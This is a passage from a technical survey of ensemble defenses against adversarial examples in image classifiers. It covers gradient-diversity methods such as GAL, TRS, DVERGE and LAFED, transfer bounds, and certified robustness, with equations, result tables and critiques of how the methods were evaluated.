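Training minimises the members' average cross-entropy loss plus $\lambda$ times GAL, with $\lambda=0.5$. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the most aligned pair gets at most $e^2\approx7.4$ times the weight of the least aligned. GAL therefore approximates the maximum only loosely and behaves more like an average over pairs. Two members' gradients can point in opposite directions, but the average pairwise cosine among $M$ members cannot fall below $-1/(M-1)$, which is −0.25 for the ensembles of five in the experiments.

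GAL does not train well with ReLU, the most common activation function. ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so its slope there is zero and the input gradient contains many zeros. Those entries contribute nothing to the dot products in GAL, so they give training no signal. Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore use leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs. They also train on noisy copies of the images so that the gradients separate around each image, not only at the image itself.

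The tests cover only black-box attackers. The attacker trains a separate ensemble of five networks with the same architecture and data, and uses it to make adversarial examples. For each ensemble of five ResNet-20 networks, the table gives the lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy under any of five attacks. In the last two rows, the members also trained on FGSM examples from a frozen network, which is Ensemble Adversarial Training with a single fixed source.

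| Training | Clean | Worst attack, ℓ∞ 0.03 | Worst attack, ℓ∞ 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| GAL | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Ensemble Adversarial Training | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |

GAL alone protected less than Ensemble Adversarial Training alone, but combining the two raised the latter's accuracy by 5 points at the smaller limit and 16 at the larger, while lowering accuracy on clean images by 3. Some of this may be due to noise added to the training images, which Kariyappa and Qureshi describe only for the ensembles trained with GAL. Mixing architectures did not remove the need for GAL. The accuracy of an ordinary ensemble of two residual networks and three plain convolutional ones fell to 10.6% at the smaller limit, and adding GAL raised this to 42.4%.

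*TRS* (2021), which introduces a competing method, reported white-box results two years later. Against 1,000 steps of PGD, an ensemble trained with GAL had 7.8% accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01 and 0.3% at 0.02. Against examples transferred from ordinary ensembles, its accuracy at 0.02 was 58.9%. GAL therefore makes an ensemble harder to attack with transferred examples, but an attacker who has the parameters can still find a perturbation that fools the whole ensemble.

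### Perpendicular gradients in a linear example

Even when members are linear, so that each has the same gradient at every input, the value of perpendicular gradients depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. For example, two linear members might classify two-pixel images, each with a margin of 1 on the clean image and failing when its margin reaches zero. If the average of the two has weights $\bar w$, the smallest perturbation that defeats it has size $1/\|\bar w\|_1$ in the ℓ∞ norm and $1/\|\bar w\|_2$ in the ℓ2 norm, where $\|\bar w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

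| Weights of the two members | ℓ∞, one member | ℓ∞, average | ℓ2, one member | ℓ2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |

The cosine is zero in both rows. In the first row, the members rely on different pixels, as in the earlier example of a cat's ears and tail. The ℓ∞ perturbation (−1, −1) fools both members, so averaging them adds no robustness against an ℓ∞ attacker. An ℓ2 attacker, however, needs a perturbation 1.41 times as large as for a single member.

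In the second row, both members use both pixels but give the second opposite signs. Any change to that pixel lowers one member's margin and raises the other's. The attacker therefore has to change only the first pixel, with the perturbation (−2, 0), so averaging doubles the ℓ∞ perturbation needed.

Cosine similarity is therefore a natural measure of diversity for ℓ2 attacks but an unreliable one for the ℓ∞ attacks that most papers use to test these ensembles. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, averaging helps only where the members' gradients have opposite signs at the same pixel. Two gradients with equal magnitude at every pixel and a cosine of zero would have opposite signs at half of the pixels and give the full doubling, whereas two gradients concentrated on different parts of the image would give no benefit, even though their cosine is also near zero.

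### Bounds on transfer

Deep networks are not linear, so their gradients change as the attacker moves away from the image. *TRS* takes this into account in two bounds on how often an attack made on a network $F$ also fools a network $G$. An attack transfers, in this definition, if both networks classify the clean image correctly and the attacked image wrongly. The bounds assume that each network is $\beta$-smooth:

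$$\|\nabla_x\ell(x_1,y)-\nabla_x\ell(x_2,y)\|_2\le\beta\,\|x_1-x_2\|_2$$

A small $\beta$ means that the gradient changes slowly, and $\beta=0$ means that it never changes. Let $\overline S$ and $\underline S$ be the highest and lowest cosine between the two networks' loss gradients over all inputs and labels, and let the perturbation have ℓ2 length at most $\varepsilon$. If no gradient is longer than $B$, then

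$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\ \le\ \frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\overline S}{2}}\Big)-\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the networks' average losses on clean images, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either network gives to any wrong label on a clean image.

The square root equals $\cos(\varphi/2)$, where $\varphi$ is the smallest angle between the two gradients. The same factor applies to an attacker who aims midway between two linear classifiers. Smoothness limits how much the true losses can differ from this linear estimate. The proof then shows that an attack can transfer only if at least one of the networks already had a high loss on the clean image. Markov's inequality implies that this is rare when the average loss is low.

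Halving the gradients' maximum length $B$ lowers the bound more than making the gradients perpendicular. Suppose the average losses are 0.05 each, $\ell_{\min}=3$, $\varepsilon B=1$ and $\beta\varepsilon^2=0.1$. The bound is then 11.1% with identical gradients and 8.4% with perpendicular ones. If the gradients stay identical but $B$ is halved, it is 5.3%.

If $F$ and $G$ are the same network, their gradients are identical and every successful attack transfers, so the bound limits how often an attack succeeds on one network by itself. The theorem therefore applies mainly where single networks are already fairly robust. The bound also depends on the worst clean image. If either network confidently misclassifies even one image, $\ell_{\min}$ is close to zero, the denominator is negative, and the theorem gives no bound. Real classifiers make such mistakes, so the formula is more useful as a guide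 to training than as a guarantee for a trained network.

The lower bound covers the opposite situation, in which similar gradients make transfer unavoidable. If the attack fails on $F$ with probability at most $\alpha$, and $\eta_F$ and $\eta_G$ are the clean error rates, then

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)-(\eta_F+\eta_G)-\frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha)-c_F(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon-c_G}-\frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon-c_G}\sqrt{2-2\underline S}$$

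A perturbation must extend at least $c_F$ along $F$'s gradient to fool $F$, while extending $c_G$ along $G$'s gradient is enough to fool $G$. Both constants account for curvature, so $c_F$ falls and $c_G$ rises as $\beta$ grows, and either change weakens the bound.

For an attack that always succeeds on $F$, with error rates of 5% each, $c_F=0.9\varepsilon$ and $c_G=0.5\varepsilon$, the bound guarantees 42% transfer if the cosine never falls below 0.99, and 7% if it never falls below 0.95. If the minimum cosine is below about 0.94, the bound guarantees nothing. Two separately trained deep networks are very unlikely to have gradients that similar at every input, so this bound, too, shows little more than the direction in which gradient similarity affects transfer.

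### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

Smoothness matters because training can move two gradients apart without moving the decision boundaries apart. Let $t$ and $u$ measure how far the attacker has moved in two perpendicular directions, and suppose two members have the margins

$$h_{1,2}=1-t+0.01\sin(100t)\mp0.1u$$

At the clean image, where $t=u=0$, the slope of the sine term cancels the slope of $-t$. Only the term in $u$ remains, so the two gradients point in opposite directions and their cosine is −1, the best value GAL can reach. Yet moving 1.02 along $t$ makes both margins negative. Without the sine term, the boundaries would be in almost the same place and the cosine would be 0.98.

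A ripple this small hardly affects the predictions, but it makes the gradient change very fast, with $\beta$ at about 100. A network that learns such ripples lowers a penalty on gradient alignment without gaining robustness, much as a network in single-step adversarial training can lower its loss by weakening the attacks it trains on.

### The TRS loss

Transferability Reduced Smooth training (TRS) penalises alignment and roughness together. For each pair of members $a$ and $b$, it adds to the average cross-entropy loss

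$$\lambda_a\,\big|\cos(g_a,g_b)\big|+\lambda_b\max_{\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le\delta}\Big(\|\nabla_{\hat x}\ell_a\|_2+\|\nabla_{\hat x}\ell_b\|_2\Big)$$

averaged over all pairs. The absolute value makes perpendicular gradients the target. GAL rewards opposite gradients, with which any small change that helps one member harms the other, and *TRS* treats this as contradiction between the members and not useful diversity.

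The second term penalises the length of the gradients at the worst point $\hat x$ near the image, on the argument that short gradients throughout a region also tend to make a network smooth. Penalising $\beta$ itself would be hard to do directly. Short gradients also limit the loss directly, because if a member's gradient is nowhere longer than $B$ in a region, its loss can rise by at most $B$ times the distance moved there. The term therefore makes each member harder to attack by itself, whether or not the members differ. Its min–max form resembles ordinary adversarial training.

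Finding the worst point exactly is impractical, so training searches for it with six steps of projected gradient ascent, each of size $\delta/3$, and gradually widens the radius $\delta$. On MNIST, a single step gave 70.1% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.15, compared with 85.1% for six steps and 85.5% for twenty. Using six steps makes TRS slow to train. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 1,292 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 350 for DVERGE, 139 for GAL and 33 for ADP, so the full 200 passes took about three days.

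### What each term contributes

The next table compares ensembles of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, none of them hardened with ordinary adversarial training. PGD ran for 1,000 steps, and the transferred examples came from ordinary ensembles.

| Method | Clean | PGD, ℓ∞ 0.01 | PGD, ℓ∞ 0.02 | Transfer, ℓ∞ 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 91.6% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 7.8% | 0.3% | 39.1% |
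| DVERGE | 91.9% | 35.7% | 8.8% | 49.8% |
| TRS | 86.7% | 50.2% | 14.5% | 65.8% |

TRS was the most robust method and had the lowest accuracy on clean images. Its results hardly changed between 50 and 1,000 PGD steps, so the attack had probably converged, although none of the paper's white-box attacks was designed for ensembles. Even against these attacks, its accuracy was 14.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.02, which is low for a limit well below the usual 8/255.

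Training with each term alone shows where the robustness comes from. These figures are for PGD with 50 steps, and for FGSM.

| Terms in the loss | MNIST, PGD 0.15 | CIFAR-10, PGD 0.02 | CIFAR-10, FGSM 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.0% |
| Smoothness | 80.7% | 13.8% | 9.3% |
| Both | 85.1% | 15.1% | 24.9% |

An ensemble trained to push its members' gradients apart, without smoothing, had no robustness to PGD. But it kept 35.0% accuracy under FGSM at twice the limit, as one would expect if training had only made the gradient at the image misleading. Smoothness alone gave almost all of the robustness, and gradient diversity added 4.4 points on MNIST and 1.3 on CIFAR-10.

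Those additions are small compared with the effect of tuning. Across eight settings of $\lambda_a$, $\lambda_b$ and the final radius, TRS's accuracy in the MNIST test ranged from 57.4% to 85.1%, and the headline figure is the best of the eight. Repeating the attack with different random starts changed the CIFAR-10 figure by at most one point, but *TRS* does not report how much the figure varies between training runs. There is strong evidence that smoothing helps, but only weak evidence that gradient diversity adds to it.

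The smoothing also has to cover points other than the image itself. A variant that penalised the gradients' length only at the image had 30.2% accuracy in the MNIST test instead of 85.1%.

The gain nearly disappears when the members are adversarially trained. The paper hardened three networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03, with and without the TRS terms, and measured accuracy under PGD on the images each ensemble had classified correctly before the attack. TRS raised accuracy from 88.4% to 90.7% at an attack limit of 0.01, and from 76.1% to 76.6% at 0.02. Counting only those images can inflate the score of an ensemble that classifies fewer clean images correctly, because the images it misses are probably the hard ones. The comparison includes neither clean accuracy nor attacks at the 0.03 limit used in training.

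On MNIST, with transferred examples at a perturbation limit of 0.40, twice the training limit, the hardened ensemble's accuracy fell to 8.1%, while the one with TRS stayed at 98.5%. At the largest limit tested on CIFAR-10, the difference was half a percentage point.

### Saliency maps and negative correlation

Bogun, Kostadinov and Borth (2022) apply the same formula as GAL to saliency maps in *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries*. A saliency map is the gradient of a network's output for the true class and shows which pixels that output is most sensitive to. Bogun and colleagues argue that using saliency maps avoids attention to wrong classes and works with any loss function.

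The difference from GAL may be smaller than it sounds. With the cross-entropy loss $L=-\log p_y$, the loss gradient is $-\nabla p_y/p_y$, which is the gradient of the true class's probability multiplied by a negative number. The cosine between two members is therefore the same whether it is computed from loss gradients or probability gradients. The two methods differ only if the network's "output" here means its logit rather than its probability.

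Under a white-box PGD attack on MNIST with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, an ensemble of three networks had 21.4% accuracy with the saliency term, 14.4% with GAL and 10.6% with DVERGE. Combining the saliency term with DVERGE gave 54.7%. However, the attack took ten steps of one tenth of the limit, the same schedule that badly overstated ADP's robustness. On CIFAR-10 at the same limit, which is nearly ten times the usual one, neither the saliency term alone nor its combination with DVERGE exceeded 3%.

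Cosines ignore the gradients' lengths, but lengths matter when an ensemble averages its members. If one gradient is ten times as long as another, the mean points almost entirely along the longer one, and a perpendicular second member changes little. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble*, therefore control both direction and length. They describe an earlier method by Dabouei and co-authors with the same two aims, and add the idea that each member should compensate for the others during training. Let $\bar g$ be the mean gradient and $n$ the mean gradient length. The two terms for member $i$ are

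$$\cos(g_i,\bar g)\sum_{j\ne i}\cos(g_j,\bar g)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{n^2}\big(\|g_i\|_2-n\big)\sum_{j\ne i}\big(\|g_j\|_2-n\big)$$

When the other members lean towards the mean gradient, minimising the first term turns member $i$ away from it. Luo and colleagues intend the second term to balance the gradient lengths, so that an attacker cannot exploit one especially sensitive member. But deviations from the mean length $n$ add up to zero, so the other members' deviations sum to minus member $i$'s own. The term therefore equals $-(\|g_i\|_2-n)^2/n^2$, and minimising it would make the lengths more unequal.

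### Confidence margins and gradient diversity

All the results so far depend on the attacks used to measure them. A certificate instead proves that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the prediction for a particular image. For an ensemble that averages probabilities, a basic certificate follows from the same ingredients as the TRS bounds. Let $\bar h(x)$ be the confidence margin, meaning the mean probability of the true class minus that of some wrong class. If the gradient of $\bar h$ changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, then for every perturbation of ℓ2 length at most $\varepsilon$,

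$$\bar h(x+\delta)\ \ge\ \bar h(x)-\varepsilon\,\|\nabla\bar h(x)\|_2-\tfrac12\beta\varepsilon^2$$

The true class stays ahead if the right-hand side is positive for every wrong class. Conversely, if $\bar h(x)$ is less than $\varepsilon\|\nabla\bar h(x)\|_2-\tfrac12\beta\varepsilon^2$ for some wrong class, a step directly against the gradient changes the prediction. When $\beta$ is small, the two thresholds nearly coincide, so robustness depends on a large margin and a short mean gradient. Diverse members shorten the mean gradient because their gradients partly cancel. *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (2022), by Yang, Li and co-authors, also centres on two conditions, confidence margins and diversified gradients.

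Suppose three members each have a margin of 0.6 and a margin gradient of length 1, and $\beta=0.2$. If the gradients are identical, the certificate holds for perturbations up to size 0.57. If they are perpendicular, the mean gradient has length 0.58 and the certificate holds up to 0.90. But if diversity training cut the average margin to 0.38, the certificate would hold only up to about 0.59, which would remove nearly all of the benefit.

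This calculation requires a proven value of $\beta$, but the values one can prove for an ordinary deep network are usually far too large to be useful. Practical certificates use other methods to avoid this problem.

### Certifying an ensemble as one network

*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* computes an outer bound on all the outputs a network can produce under the allowed perturbations. If the true class scores highest everywhere within that bound, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction. Averaging is linear, so one can treat an averaging ensemble as a single larger network with one more linear layer and use the same procedure.

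The paper also considers a unanimity rule, under which the ensemble rejects any image on which its members disagree. This rule fails only if one perturbation makes every member predict the same wrong class. Certifying the average is enough to rule that out, because if the true class has a higher total score than a given wrong class, at least one member must score the true class higher and will not predict the wrong one.

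Each member in the experiments was trained to be provably robust only for images of certain MNIST digits, which differ from member to member. The table gives the share of test images certified robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1.

| Ensemble | Certified | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| One network, robust for all digits | 72.7% | 5.0% |
| Two specialists, averaged | 78.1% | 3.0% |
| Five specialists, averaged | 85.3% | 1.7% |
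| Ten specialists, averaged | 85.6% | 1.5% |

Each certificate covers every perturbation of that image within the limit, including any designed against the whole ensemble. Under the unanimity rule, it guarantees only that an attacker cannot make all the members agree on a wrong answer. The attacker may still be able to make the ensemble reject the image. The ensemble of ten already rejected 9.7% of clean images under that rule.

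Majority voting worked badly with a simpler method that certifies each member separately, because three of the five members must be robust on the same image, and members that specialize in different digits almost never are. The comparison did not include a single network as large as the ensemble, so some of the gain may come from size. The networks had only five layers, and the method does not scale to much larger ones.

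### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing scales better because it needs no access to a network's internals. The procedure adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and outputs the most common class. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, apply it to an ensemble by letting the members vote on each noisy copy. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $\underline{P_A}$ a lower confidence limit on the probability of the winning class. If $\underline{P_A}$ exceeds one half, the prediction is constant for all perturbations of ℓ2 length up to

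$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{P_A})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.5$, raising $\underline{P_A}$ from 0.80 to 0.85 extends the radius from 0.42 to 0.52. An ensemble can therefore earn a larger certificate simply by voting more consistently under random noise. Its members do not need to have different weaknesses under attack.

CEAR trains five networks for each ensemble and gives them different amounts of noise, up to 50% more or less than a base level. The networks learn from a teacher network's softened class probabilities. At test time, one version of the ensemble weights each network by its certified accuracy on separate validation images. Another takes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the networks' probability vectors, to limit the influence of a few extreme outputs.

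The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that each method classified correctly and certified at a given radius. SWEEN is an earlier weighted ensemble.

| Method | σ = 0.25, R = 0.5 | σ = 0.5, R = 1.0 | σ = 1.0, R = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One smoothed network | 37% | 15% | 11% |
| SWEEN | 46% | 20% | 16% |
| CEAR, weighted, same noise | 47% | 22% | 15% |
| CEAR, weighted, varied noise | 49% | 23% | 20% |
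| CEAR, geometric median, same noise | 51% | 25% | 16% |

Varied noise raised the weighted version's accuracy by one to five points in these columns, but at $\sigma=0.25$ it lowered accuracy at radius zero from 79% to 76%. With the geometric median, the version without varied noise did better at small radii. SWEEN already achieved most of the improvement over one network, so the benefit of having several networks is clearer than the benefit of making them differ.

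Because these certificates rely on sampling, they hold with a chosen level of confidence. They apply to the prediction over many noisy copies of the input, not to a single pass through the ensemble. They cover only ℓ2 perturbations. A perturbation within the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to about 1.74, and the best certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75 was 10%.

Sadig and colleagues also report attacks that the certificates do not cover. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, the attacker succeeded 46% of the time against CEAR and 60% against SWEEN. These attacks targeted one member at a time, and part of CEAR's design is meant to obscure the gradients they follow. Athalye and colleagues had shown that obscuring gradients is an unreliable defense. An attack on all five networks together, averaged over the random noise, would be a much harder test.

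## Diversity in the features each member relies on

Training that pushes gradients apart can leave two members relying on the same features, because a gradient describes a network's behavior only near one input. DVERGE, by Yang and colleagues, targets the features more directly. It changes the pixels of images slightly to mislead one member, then trains the other members to classify the changed images correctly.

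### Feature distillation

Feature distillation is representation inversion with a limit on how far the starting image may change. Take a target image $x$ with label $y$, such as a cat, and a source image $x_s$ with label $y_s$, such as a truck. Let $f_i^{\,l}$ be the output of layer $l$ in member $i$, before the activation function. The distilled image is

$$x'_i(x,x_s)=\arg\min_z\ \big\|f_i^{\,l}(z)-f_i^{\,l}(x)\big\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|z-x_s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

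PGD with momentum approximately solves this in ten steps. The result still looks like the truck, but its activations in member $i$ are close to the cat's, so member $i$ tends to classify it as a cat. The pixel changes therefore contain features that member $i$ uses to recognise cats but that people barely notice. Feature distillation is in effect a targeted attack on a layer's activations.

Ordinary networks share many of these features. Yang and colleagues distilled images with one undefended ResNet-20 and measured a second one's loss on the correct label, here the truck. The average loss was 1.7 at a limit of 0.03 and 4.7 at 0.07. A network that spread its probability evenly over ten classes would have a loss of 2.3, so at the larger limit the second network was often confidently wrong about images made to mislead the first.

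### From a diversity measure to a training loss

If member $j$ also classifies the distilled truck as a cat, the two members share that weakness. Yang and colleagues define the vulnerability diversity of two members as their average loss on the cat label, each tested on images distilled with the other:

$$d(f_i,f_j)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\Big[L_i\big(x'_j(x,x_s),y\big)+L_j\big(x'_i(x,x_s),y\big)\Big]$$

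The average runs over random pairs of images and random layers. A low value means the images mislead both members in the same way.

The obvious training objective for member $i$ would subtract this measure from its ordinary loss:

$$\min_{f_i}\ \mathbb E\big[L_i(x,y)\big]-\alpha\sum_{j\ne i}d(f_i,f_j)$$

Training to maximize the diversity term can diverge because the term is a cross-entropy, which has no upper bound. Lowering the probability of "cat" from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6 to the cross-entropy for that label, although the prediction hardly changes. The ordinary loss cannot fall below zero, so training could keep increasing the diversity term at the expense of accuracy.

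The objective has two other faults. It rewards member $i$ for not predicting "cat" but not for predicting "truck", so "horse" would do just as well. Also, as *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* points out, the distilled image works as an adversarial example only when the two images belong to different classes. A random pair of CIFAR-10 images belongs to the same class about one time in ten, and maximising the loss on such a pair would train the member to misclassify a correctly labelled image.

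Yang and colleagues instead minimise the loss on the source label:

$$\min_{f_i}\ \mathbb E\sum_{j\ne i}L_i\big(x'_j(x,x_s),y_s\big)$$

No term can be negative, and the loss is lowest when member $i$ recognises the truck in every image distilled with another member. Yang and colleagues leave out the loss on clean images because the distilled images are so close to the clean ones.

### Training the members in turn

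The full procedure is:

1. Train every member on clean images in the ordinary way.
2. At the start of each pass through the data, pick a random layer for distillation.
3. For each batch of target images, draw a random batch of source images and distil one set of images with each member.
4. Update each member in turn with one gradient step on the images distilled with all the others, using the source labels.

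In ordinary adversarial training, the perturbation targets the member being trained, which penalises all its fragile features. In DVERGE, the perturbation reverses features that another member uses, so member $i$ can lower its loss by switching to different features, which may be just as fragile. Yang and colleagues want this switch because fragile features are plentiful and help members classify clean images.

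Ensemble Adversarial Training also uses attacks made with other networks, but those networks are frozen and only one network learns. In DVERGE, each member supplies attacks for the others while it trains on theirs. If member $i$ starts to rely on a new fragile feature, later images distilled with it will contain that feature, and training on them will discourage the others from using it.

Training three ResNet-20 networks this way took 10.5 hours, compared with 11.5 for adversarial training. The computation grows quickly with the size of the ensemble, since each of the $M$ members trains on $M-1$ sets of images. That makes six sets per batch for three members and 56 for eight, although the program distils only one set with each member and reuses it.

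### Low transfer between members

Yang and colleagues measured transfer by attacking each member on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images that all members classified correctly, using 50 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03. In a three-member DVERGE ensemble, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one member also fooled another. The rate was 60% to 70% for ADP and above 80% between two of the three GAL members.

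The next table shows how the whole ensembles performed. The transferred attacks came from three ordinary ensembles, with ten attack runs on each, and an image counted as correct only if all 30 attacks failed. In the "same method" column, the attacker trained its own ensembles with the same defence as the target.

| Ensemble | Clean | Transfer, 0.03 | Transfer, 0.03, same method | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.03 |
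|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAL, 3 members | 88.3% | 39.8% | 13.8% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
| GAL, 8 members | 92.4% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 38.8% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 91.3% | 51.0% | 23.8% | 37.4% | 2.2% |
| DVERGE, 5 members | 91.9% | 55.0% | 26.7% | 47.7% | 5.2% |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 56.5% | 10.7% |

DVERGE was more robust than GAL throughout and improved as the ensemble grew, though its clean accuracy was two to three points lower than that of ordinary ensembles. But low transfer between members gave little protection against an attack on all of them. At the 0.03 limit, attacks on one member rarely fooled another, yet a joint white-box attack left the three-member ensemble with 2.2% accuracy.

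A DVERGE ensemble is about half as accurate under attacks made with other DVERGE ensembles as under attacks made with ordinary ensembles. Separately trained DVERGE ensembles must therefore still share many weaknesses, even if the members within each one do not.

Results for different distillation layers also show that low transfer between members is not enough to make an ensemble robust. Distilling only from deep layers gave less transfer than distilling from shallow ones, but it made the ensemble less robust. Under transferred attacks at 0.03, a three-member ensemble had 37.3% accuracy when distillation used only the output layer, 50.7% when it used the first block of layers, and 51.0% when layers were chosen at random. Yang and colleagues found, to their surprise, that distilling from shallow layers made each member more robust by itself.

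A larger distillation limit usually lowered transfer, so Yang and colleagues used 0.07 for three-member ensembles. But in a five-member ensemble trained at that limit, 79% of attacks on the second member also fooled the fourth, and 48% of attacks on the fourth fooled the second. Yang and colleagues did not explain this result and used 0.05 for the larger ensembles. The members may have run out of separate features to use.

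### Adding DVERGE to adversarial training

Yang and colleagues also combined the DVERGE loss with ordinary adversarial training. For each member, they minimised

$$\mathbb E\Big[\lambda\sum_{j\ne i}L_i\big(x'_j(x,x_s),y_s\big)+\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255}L_i(x_s+\delta,y_s)\Big]$$

with $\lambda=1$. The table compares the result with adversarial training alone. All figures are averages of three training runs.

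| Ensemble | Clean | Transfer, 0.03 | Transfer, 0.07 | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.03 | White-box, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened, 3 members | 77.2% | 73.2% | 62.7% | 69.1% | 48.2% | 26.1% |
| Hardened, 5 members | 78.6% | 73.8% | 63.3% | 69.6% | 48.5% | 26.2% |
| Hardened, 8 members | 79.4% | 74.9% | 63.9% | 70.9% | 48.9% | 26.6% |
| With DVERGE, 3 members | 81.4% | 75.3% | 62.6% | 71.4% | 44.1% | 19.8% |
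| With DVERGE, 5 members | 83.4% | 76.6% | 61.7% | 73.2% | 42.2% | 17.2% |
| With DVERGE, 8 members | 85.0% | 76.8% | 57.9% | 72.3% | 40.8% | 14.8% |

DVERGE raised clean accuracy by four to six points and accuracy under transferred attacks with a perturbation size of 0.03 by two to three points. It also slightly raised accuracy under white-box attacks at 0.01. At 0.03, roughly the limit used for hardening, it lowered white-box accuracy by 4.1 points with three members, 6.3 with five and 8.1 with eight.

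The gain against transferred attacks comes entirely from higher clean accuracy, since DVERGE did not make the hardened ensembles' correct answers harder to overturn. At 0.03, the hardened ensemble of five kept 94% of its correct answers without DVERGE (73.8 out of 78.6) and 92% with it (76.6 out of 83.4). The ensembles of three and eight show the same pattern.

### Is capacity the cause?

Yang and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the limited capacity of an ensemble of a given size. Capacity used to learn robust features is not available for diverse non-robust ones, and vice versa. When they halved $\lambda$ in the eight-member ensemble, clean accuracy fell and robustness to large perturbations rose, as expected from this explanation.

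But almost any two competing losses would behave this way. In the Gaussian example of Ilyas and colleagues, hardening moves the linear classifier away from the most accurate solution even though the classifier has enough capacity.

The loss in robustness doubled when the ensemble grew from three networks to eight, but this is weak evidence about capacity. If limited capacity caused the loss, it should have shrunk, because eight networks have more capacity in total than three. However, the larger ensemble also gave more weight to the DVERGE loss, which is a sum over the other members. With $\lambda=1$, each member's objective contains two DVERGE terms per adversarial term in an ensemble of three, and seven in an ensemble of eight. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that adding members shifts the balance towards DVERGE in this way.

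The two sets of ensembles also differ in the attacks used to train them. Yang and colleagues attacked the whole ensemble when they used adversarial training alone, but attacked each member separately when they added DVERGE, choosing whichever worked better in each case. Still, joint hardening worked better than separate hardening for Grefenstette and colleagues, so some of the 4.1-point loss with three members may come from this change.

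A better test would keep the number of members and all the weights fixed, enlarge each network, and see whether the loss shrinks. No published experiment seems to do this. In *AUTE*, Huang, Su and colleagues (2025) partly answer the question by comparing ensembles trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10. Eight ResNet-20 networks had 78.0% clean accuracy and 50.7% under AutoAttack at 8/255. An ensemble of ResNet-18 networks, which are much larger, had 81.6% and 55.2%. Small members seem to limit both kinds of accuracy, as the capacity argument assumes, but these ensembles were trained without a diversity term.

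*AUTE* also reports that adding ADP's terms to a hardened three-member ensemble lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.0% to 44.6%. Capacity for extra features does not easily explain this drop, because ADP does not require the members to learn more features. A term that instead pulls each member's predictions towards those of the others raised accuracy from 52.0% to 53.5%. Diversity terms may therefore interfere with hardening simply because they pull the members' outputs in a different direction.

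### Mixing the distilled images

LAFED (Zhuang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) removes DVERGE's link between ensemble size and the weight of the diversity loss. Its designers were mainly concerned, though, that DVERGE trains its members on very similar images. Any two members share one of their two sources of distilled images in an ensemble of three, and eight of nine in an ensemble of ten. When Zhuang and colleagues passed pairs of training batches through a separate network, the outputs had a correlation of 0.94 for three members and 1.0 for ten.

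To test whether similar data matter, they trained two undefended networks on halves of CIFAR-10 that overlapped to different degrees. Attacks transferred more often as the overlap grew. Their remedy is to give each member its own mixture of the distilled images. When training member $i$, the program picks another member $j$ at random and combines the activations at a random layer $t$:

$$w\,f_i^{\,t}(x'_j)+\frac{1-w}{M-2}\sum_{k\ne i,j}f_i^{\,t}(x'_k),\qquad w\sim\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$$

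The later layers of member $i$ then classify this mixture. With five members and $w=0.7$, the image distilled with member $j$ contributes 70% and the other three contribute 10% each. All the images have the same source, so the correct answer is still $y_s$.

LAFED also gives each member a different amount of label smoothing. The target probability for the correct class is 1 for the first member and falls with each later member, to about 0.69 for the eighth. Zhuang and colleagues report that this makes the members' representations cluster to different degrees. In an ensemble of five without adversarial training, mixing alone gave 51.3% accuracy under white-box PGD at 0.01, smoothing alone gave 46.1%, and the two together gave 55.6%.

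Part of LAFED's reported advantage over DVERGE probably comes from a larger distillation limit. Zhuang and colleagues used 0.07 for every LAFED ensemble but kept DVERGE at 0.05 for five or more members. Yang and colleagues had also tried 0.07, which allows a rough comparison across the two papers:

| Ensemble, distillation limit 0.07 | Clean | Transfer, 0.03 | White-box, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE, 5 members | 90.2% | 66.5% | 42.3% |
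| LAFED, 5 members | 91.4% | 67.1% | 51.3% |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 89.2% | 71.3% | 52.4% |
| LAFED, 8 members | 91.0% | 71.4% | 56.5% |

LAFED and DVERGE resist transfer almost equally well. LAFED has better clean accuracy and white-box robustness, though DVERGE with the smaller limit reached 57.9% white-box accuracy with eight members. The five-member LAFED figures match those for mixing without smoothing, so the full method may do somewhat better than the table shows.

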